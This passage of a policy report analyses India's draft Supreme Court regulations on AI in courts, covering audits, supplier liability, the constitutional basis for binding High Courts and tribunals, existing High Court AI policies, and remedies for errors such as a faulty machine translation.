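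A court can add both software and judges, and the software may arrive sooner. But the example suggests that AI alone will not clear the backlog, so the backlog is a weak reason to accept tools with poor safeguards. A transcription tool, for instance, cannot fix delays caused by absent witnesses. According to The Hitavada's *Govt earmarks Rs 2,010 crto boost judicial infra,eCourt modernisation* (2026), Law Minister Arjun Ram Meghwal also told Parliament that the speed of cases depends on the quality of the investigation, the availability of evidence and the participation of the parties.

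The burden of proof should therefore depend on the task. The draft's presumption makes sense for tools whose mistakes staff can easily find and correct, such as software that compiles backlog statistics. For tools that record evidence, screen urgent petitions or draft judgments, the supplier should first have to show in a trial run that the tool is accurate. This would provide the phased rollout SCAORA wants where errors are most serious, without delaying other tools.

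### In-house audits and software that changes

Regulation 38 requires courts to conduct audits "in-house" at least once a year. No one may share source code, algorithms or datasets with a third party for an audit outside the court's premises. But regulation 12 requires "independent oversight" for uses that pose higher risks to liberty or rights. If the Secretariat audited a tool whose trial it had supervised, the audit would not be very independent, because it might expose the Secretariat's own mistakes.

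If "in-house" describes the place and not the staff, the rules may allow outside specialists to inspect a tool inside the courthouse. National Law University, Jodhpur would let vetted outside auditors test how a tool behaves but restrict their access to its source code. Testing behaviour would be enough to audit a transcription tool. If auditors checked 300 randomly chosen spoken numbers and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the tool gets fewer than 1 in 100 wrong, because a tool with a 1 per cent error rate would pass only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

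A yearly audit can still miss changes between audits. In the example, the faulty update came after eight months, so the next audit could have been four months away. National Law University, Jodhpur calls the annual cycle "meaningless for cloud-hosted models updated weekly". It wants any material update to cancel the approval until the authorities reassess the tool through the fast track.

That proposal would not work for the transcription tool, because the fast track excludes tools that handle parties' personal data. Weekly updates could also put a tool out of service every week. A contract that keeps the court on a fixed version would be more practical. The court could run the same standard test on each update and install it only if the results were no worse. Urgent security repairs could follow a quicker procedure. The draft requires continuous monitoring but does not expressly require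 suppliers to announce updates.

A dozen court tools may be built on the same AI model. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes that the Apex Body approve the model once and each AI Committee approve only particular uses of it. The 25 High Courts would then not have to repeat the same tests, and a fault in the model would be easier to trace across all the tools that depend on it.

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, need different checks. Regulation 23 mentions an "autonomous AI agent" but does not define the term. An agent might register a petition, schedule a hearing and notify the parties before anyone had done the human review that the draft requires. National Law University, Jodhpur, recommends logging every action and requiring human approval before an agent changes a court record.

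### High-risk tools, the register and seats for lawyers

The draft rules do not define "High-Risk AI Tools", so suppliers could dispute which tools need the explainability documentation that regulation 46 requires. Regulation 7 refers to high-risk applications that affect liberty or any lawful right, which would probably include transcribing testimony, but a supplier could reply that the EU does not classify transcription as high-risk.

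National Law University, Jodhpur ranks translation as low risk in its proposed classification, but elsewhere in the same submission it calls for compulsory testing of software that translates documents in criminal trials. A translation error in a confession is much more serious than one in a circular about court holidays. The definition should therefore depend on what the court uses a tool for, and a list of tools is not enough.

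The rule on publishing the AI Register is also weak. The draft does not clearly require courts to publish the register, and it makes publication on a court's website "subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security". Courts can justifiably withhold details of a tool's weaknesses that could help an attacker. But the rules could require them to publish at least each tool's name, purpose, supplier, approval date and latest audit result, which would rarely help an attacker. A lawyer who doubted the accuracy of a transcript could then check whether the tool that produced it had recently failed an audit.

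Lawyers would have little say in approvals. The draft reserves a place on the Apex Body for at least one advocate with expertise in technology law or a related field, but none on the AI Committees. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association wants its own seat on the Apex Body, and practising advocates on the AI Committees, the Judicial Committee and the Case and Data Management Committee. Lawyers are well placed to notice errors because they read the transcripts and receive the notices of defects. But a district trial lawyer would know more than a Supreme Court lawyer about how a transcription tool performs in that district's courts, so local bar associations could nominate members to the High Courts' AI Committees.

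### Liability for a supplier's mistakes

Contracts with private suppliers must require the supplier to indemnify the court against liability for harm caused by defects in the supplier's system. They must also divide liability between the court and the supplier for incidents and harm to litigants, and specify the consequences of a breach. A supplier that fails to report an incident without delay may lose the contract.

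The indemnity protects the court, but regulation 46 would not itself give the victim or the accused a claim against the company if the false distance in the transcript led to a wrongful acquittal or conviction. The indemnity may rarely apply, because Indian law largely protects judges from lawsuits over their judicial acts.

The company could also deny that there was a defect. If it promised 97 per cent accuracy, it might argue that "fifty" was one of the expected errors and that the certifying officer should have caught it. Contracts should therefore set separate accuracy targets for names, numbers and words such as "not", and specify who pays if a court has to hear a witness again.

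Strict terms may leave courts with fewer suppliers to choose from. A small company might not be able to afford an unlimited indemnity. Large AI companies probably could, but they may refuse to provide the "complete technical documentation" of a model's design and training data that regulation 46 requires. Courts might then have to do without some of the most capable models, unless a chief justice relaxed the requirement.

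The contract terms in regulation 46 do not apply to suppliers that the government owns, controls or manages, because the draft does not count them as private entities. The National Informatics Centre's tools, LegRAA and Digital Courts 2.1, would still need assessments and audits, but the regulation would not require the agency to give the courts an indemnity or technical documentation.

### Money and technical staff

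The draft does not estimate the cost of these measures. The Committee on Infrastructure and Finance would assess the budget with the central government and the High Courts.

The courts' computerisation programme suggests that money is not the only constraint. Press Information Bureau's *Statement referred to in reply of Lok Sabha Unstarred Question No. 1131* (2026) compares the programme's budget with its spending (one crore is 10 million):

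| Financial year | Revised budget (crore rupees) | Spent (crore rupees) | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 825 | 768 | 93% |
| 2024–25 | 1,200 | 1,029 | 86% |
| 2025–26 | 1,200 | 717 | 60% |

The statement's table does not explain the growing gap. Slow procurement or a shortage of staff could be the cause, and either would also delay the approval and audit of AI tools. The government allocated another 1,200 crore in its 2026 budget, according to The Hitavada.

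If the programme's AI money were split equally, each secretariat would get about 2 crore (20 million) rupees. Salaries for five specialists, assumed to be 20 lakh (2 million) rupees a year each, would use that up in two years and leave nothing for software.

Courts may find it harder to recruit the specialists than to pay them. National Law University, Jodhpur warns that court registries often lack the expertise to audit complex systems, so audits could become superficial checklists. It also notes that the draft sets no minimum qualifications for the Secretariats' staff. Courts already depend on outside help. Bar and Bench reports that the government gave separate funds to bodies including the National Informatics Centre, the state telecom company BSNL and IIT Madras for technical support, connectivity, training and digital platforms.

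A shared audit team under the Apex Body would need far fewer specialists than 26 separate teams. It could inspect tools at each High Court, so no source code would have to leave the premises. It would also be more independent, because its members would not have approved or supervised the High Court tools they were auditing.

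## Whether the rules would bind High Courts and tribunals

The draft would apply to every court and tribunal in India, but it cites no legal power to bind them all. The Supreme Court can make procedural rules for itself but ordinarily not for the High Courts. The draft partly avoids this problem by letting each High Court's chief justice decide when the rules take effect there. It provides a special remedy only for banned uses of AI, so someone harmed by a permitted use, such as a bad machine translation, would have to rely on other law.

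### The powers in the Constitution

The Supreme Court of India's draft cites no article of the Constitution and no Act as its source. Five articles are relevant.

| Article | Who has the power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | Supreme Court | Orders needed for "complete justice", enforceable throughout India | There must be a pending case |
| 145 | Supreme Court | Rules for its own practice and procedure | The President must approve them, and Acts of Parliament prevail |
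| 225 | Each High Court | Rules for its own work | Legislation prevails |
| 227 | Each High Court | Superintendence over courts and tribunals in its territory, and general rules for those courts | The Governor must approve the rules beforehand |
| 235 | Each High Court | Control over the district courts, including judges' postings and promotions | Judges keep their rights under service law |

According to LiveLaw, SCAORA argued that Article 145 does not authorise the Supreme Court to impose binding regulations on High Courts, which have their own rule-making powers. It also complained that the draft does not specify whether it relies on Article 145 or Article 142, or is only a set of model standards.

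The argument about Article 145 is hard to rebut. *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts?* (Dave, 2026) adds that the Supreme Court is above the High Courts in appeals and precedent but not in administration. High Courts must follow the law the Supreme Court declares in its judgments, but a committee's regulations are not a judgment. The Week quotes a recent remark by Chief Justice Surya Kant that the Supreme Court is not a headmaster, and concludes that the rules should cover the Supreme Court alone. Even for the Supreme Court, rules under Article 145 would need the President's approval, which regulation 1 does not mention.

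Article 142 is not much more promising. The Supreme Court has sometimes set nationwide rules in judgments, as it did in *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997) on sexual harassment at work. Its July 2026 ruling on invented precedents already binds every court. But the Court would find it much harder to justify 57 regulations, covering committees, budgets and contract terms, as the solution to one dispute. Dave cites *P. Ramachandra Rao v. State of Karnataka* (2002), in which seven judges disapproved the Court's earlier time limits for trials as judicial legislation.

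The Court has also been reluctant to regulate government use of AI by judgment. On 13 August, it refused to hear a request for guidelines on AI use by the central and state governments (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*). Because that case concerned governments, it is only weak evidence of how the judges would treat a similar request about courts.

Parliament could give the rules a firmer basis by passing an Act. Singla (2026), in *Governing AI In Indian Courts*, thinks legislation is the proper source for powers over lawyers and litigants. But Singla points out that government is the country's largest litigant, and an Act would give it a large say in how courts handle cases against it.

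### Are they model rules?

The best reply to SCAORA is that, under regulation 1(2), the rules take effect in a High Court only when its own chief justice notifies them. There is no deadline, so a chief justice could apparently wait indefinitely. A chief justice could apparently also adopt the bans on risk scoring without the Apex Body's powers. On this reading, the rules would bind a High Court because it had chosen to adopt them.

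Model rules, however, normally let each court change the text. Dave calls the choice of date a "genuine courtesy" but objects that the Supreme Court has already fixed the substance. Regulation 24 lets the Apex Body set "minimum mandatory standards" for "compliance by all Courts", and under regulation 33 a High Court's AI Committee may add only directions consistent with them. A High Court that adopted the rules would therefore also accept standards that the Apex Body has not yet written. The draft does not specify whether the High Court could later withdraw.

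The draft works like model rules until a High Court's chief justice notifies it, when it starts to work like a national code. This probably answers the claim that the Supreme Court is imposing the rules, but a technical problem remains. The Constitution gives rule-making power to the High Court, not to its chief justice alone, and general rules for the lower courts need the Governor's approval. A notification by the chief justice might satisfy neither requirement.

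Mishra and colleagues propose a cleaner solution, in which the Supreme Court would make rules for itself under Article 145 and publish a model framework that each High Court could adopt under its own powers. They cite the Supreme Court eCommittee's model rules on live-streaming court hearings. Singla uses live-streaming as a warning, because several High Courts still do not permit it and others offer it only in some courts. Both are right, because each High Court could choose whether to adopt the framework.

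National Law University, Jodhpur, proposes requiring every High Court to bring the rules into force within 24 months of the Supreme Court doing so. This would prevent lasting differences between High Courts, but it would also remove their choice over adoption, which makes the draft defensible. California takes a middle course. According to Dave, its Judicial Council, the constitutional rule-making body for court administration, requires courts that permit generative AI to adopt a policy but lets each court write its own.

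Dave and Singla also doubt that the rules can bind people outside the courts. High Courts can address this for lawyers because section 34 of the Advocates Act lets each one set conditions for practising before it and the courts below it. Courts can also require suppliers to license their software as a term of the contract. Regulation 46(9) goes further and forbids any private company to claim exclusive rights in tools developed primarily with judicial data or public resources. Dave is probably right that this ban needs legislation to bind a company that has not agreed to it.

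### Tribunals

The draft suits tribunals less well than High Courts. The National Company Law Tribunal, for example, has benches in several cities, and these could have different rules on AI for years. Under regulation 1(2), the rules would take effect at its Mumbai bench when the Chief Justice of the Bombay High Court notified them, and at its New Delhi bench when the Chief Justice of the Delhi High Court did.

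Regulation 33 makes the Supreme Court's AI Committee responsible for national tribunals and each High Court's committee responsible for state ones. One court would therefore bring the rules into force at the Mumbai bench and another would supervise them. The definition of the Appropriate Authority adds to the confusion by mentioning a tribunal AI Committee, which regulation 33 does not create.

It is also doubtful whether a High Court could impose the rules on a tribunal. Article 227 gives High Courts superintendence over tribunals, but its clause on making general rules mentions only courts. The Companies Act, 2013 lets the company law tribunal regulate its own procedure, subject to the Act and the central government's rules. Mishra and colleagues therefore want tribunals to adopt the framework under their own rule-making powers. This would also let the company law tribunal set a single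 starting date for all its benches.

### The policies High Courts already have

At least three High Courts have issued their own instructions on AI. Kerala's policy came first, in July 2025. It is mandatory, and violations can lead to disciplinary action, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*. Kerala's district courts may use only tools that the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved. They must record every use and how a person checked the result, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*.

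The Gujarat High Court followed with its policy on 4 April 2026. Prasad (2026), in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*, quotes the policy's statement that the court issued it under Articles 225 and 227. The national draft does not name its source of power. Gujarat's policy is arguably a closer precedent for the draft than Kerala's, because it also covers the High Court's registry.

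Two days later, the Punjab and Haryana High Court sent a letter telling district judges not to use AI to write judgments or do legal research. The High Court warned that it would view any violation seriously, according to a PTI report carried by ThePrint.

| | Kerala | Gujarat | Punjab and Haryana | National draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written judgments | Banned | Banned, even if a judge reviews them | Banned | Possible with approval and a judge's independent evaluation |
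| Legal research | Approved tools only; judges must verify citations | Allowed if checked against authoritative sources | Banned | Allowed with approval |
| Who checks a translation | A qualified translator or a judge | A qualified translator or a judge who knows the language | No rule reported | A person, with no stated qualification |
| Consequence of a breach | Disciplinary action | Treated as misconduct | "Viewed seriously" | For banned uses, remedial measures such as suspending the system |

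Gujarat's policy is looser than the draft in one respect. One clause lets judges and staff use public AI tools for general research that reveals nothing about a case, whereas the draft requires prior written approval for every research tool. But the policy's introduction calls any external tool intolerable, so a cautious judge would probably avoid them all.

The Punjab and Haryana High Court's ban on using AI for research is stricter than the draft rules and may not survive their notification. A "minimum" standard normally allows stricter local rules, but regulation 16 allows restrictions on AI only as far as the problem requires. According to The Week, the High Court was worried about invented cases and confidential data. Judges could deal with both by checking every citation and using a secure research tool, so a complete ban probably goes too far for regulation 16. The final rules should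 state whether a High Court may be stricter than the national standard.

Singla asks which rules would prevail where a High Court already has a policy. The question is mostly settled in Gujarat, where the policy, as republished by TaxGuru, is subject to any direction or circular on AI in courts from the Supreme Court or its eCommittee. The other two High Courts would need to amend or withdraw their instructions to avoid leaving judges with conflicting orders.

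### Conflicts with other law and the power to relax

Under regulation 54, any other law on the same subject prevails over the draft. The draft also does not reduce judges' obligations under the Constitution, an Act or the rules of court made under them. It overrides administrative instructions where the draft gives someone more protection. A High Court's AI policy would therefore probably outrank the draft if the court adopted it as formal rules of court, but might not if the court issued it in a letter to district judges.

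Regulation 54 also limits the bans in regulation 20, which the draft calls absolute. They are absolute only for the authorities that apply the regulations. If a state legislature validly authorised courts to use risk scores, that law would prevail over the ban.

National Law University, Jodhpur, wants the regulations to override administrative rules and circulars, and to be overridden only by the Constitution and Acts. That would be simpler for judges to follow. But if "rules" included those of a High Court, the Supreme Court would again need a power to override them.

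Regulation 56 lets a chief justice relax or modify a provision for a specific court, AI system or set of circumstances, with written reasons. The chief justice may not change the bans in regulation 20 or violate the general principles in Chapter II, such as human primacy and fairness.

Mishra and colleagues warn that the ban on predicting the outcome of a dispute has no express protection because it is in regulation 16 rather than regulation 20. They overlook the second limit, which probably prevents a chief justice from waiving the ban because regulation 16 is in Chapter II. Moving the ban to regulation 20 would remove the doubt.

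A chief justice has two weeks after making a modification to inform the Apex Body. The Jodhpur submission would require consultation beforehand if the change concerned high-risk AI, personal liberty or fundamental rights. Consultation could stop a dangerous change before it harmed anyone, but the requirement would need an exception for emergencies.

### What follows a banned use

Under regulation 21, the AI Committee may respond to a banned use with remedial measures, "including the suspension" of the AI system. Mishra and colleagues object that the regulation does not provide for action against the person responsible. The word "including" leaves room for other measures, and a High Court can already discipline district judges under Article 235. It has no such power over its own judges, whom the President can remove only after both houses of Parliament vote for their removal.

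National Law University, Jodhpur, proposes suspending a system automatically during the enquiry. That makes sense for risk-scoring software, which no court may use, but less sense for a research tool that one judge has misused, because every other court in the state would lose it too.

As a separate remedy, Regulation 52 lets the injured party apply to the court that used the system. The party must apply "at the earliest opportunity", and after a hearing the court may make any orders it considers fit.

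Applying to the same court can be quick. If a prosecutor relied on a banned risk score at a bail hearing, the accused could ask the judge to disregard it that day. But if the complaint is that the judge signed an AI-written judgment after only glancing at it, the judge would be ruling on their own conduct. The Jodhpur submission would send complaints about a court's own AI use to a designated higher court. Only complaints about the judge would need to go there, since a trial judge can deal fairly with most mistakes by the registry.

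The remedy is also much weaker after judgment. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge may change a signed judgment only to correct slips or on review, and criminal courts have even less freedom. These laws prevail over the draft, so a party could not normally use an application under regulation 52 to overturn a final decision and would have to appeal instead.

### A bad machine translation

An invented case shows how little the draft offers when AI use is permitted. A woman in Gujarat sells a plot of land and sues for the unpaid part of the price. Her main evidence is a letter in Marathi in which the buyer promises to pay the balance after the harvest. The court's software mistranslates this as saying the buyer has already paid. A clerk approves the translation without reading the original closely, and the judge dismisses her claim.

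Translation is a permitted use, so regulation 52 does not obviously apply. Her lawyer could argue that the finding that the buyer had paid rested solely on AI-generated information, or that the software was an unexplainable system that affected her rights. Regulation 20 bans both. But the clerk's check weakens the first argument, and the second would succeed only if the regulation were read so broadly that it could ban most modern translation software.

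Regulation 53 preserves her remedies under other law:

- **Review:** She can ask the same court to reconsider because of an obvious error, normally within 30 days.
- **Appeal:** A higher court can reconsider the facts. She normally has 30 days to appeal to a district court or 90 days to appeal to the High Court. The original letter is already in the file, so she is asking the court to read existing evidence correctly.
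- **Complaint:** The Apex Body may hear grievances about any use of AI under regulation 23, but it can only recommend action.
- **Compensation:** She could try to sue the software company, but she would have to show that it owed her a duty and that its mistake, not the clerk's, caused her loss.

An appeal is her best option if she finds the mistake in time. If she does not read Marathi and nobody tells her that software translated the letter, she may discover the mistake after the deadline and have to persuade the court to excuse the delay. Regulation 43 requires courts to tell the parties about such uses, but failing to tell them does not count as a banned use either.

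Kerala's and Gujarat's policies would have done more to prevent the error, because they require a qualified translator or a judge to check the text. The policies would not help her much afterwards. In Gujarat, she would still have to appeal, although the clerk could face discipline for misconduct.

The Jodhpur submission would extend regulation 52 to harm from a breach of any regulation. That would cover a translation that nobody had checked properly, but not one that a competent translator had checked carefully and still got wrong, even though the woman would have lost just as much. A better test would be whether the translation contained an error that could have affected the result. If it did, the court should order a fresh translation at its own expense.

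High Courts could introduce this without waiting for a change to the draft's main remedy. Regulation 52(2) lets them set procedures for grievances about any use of AI, including permitted uses. The Code of Civil Procedure also lets them amend the civil rules on review, with the state government's approval, to address errors found after judgment.
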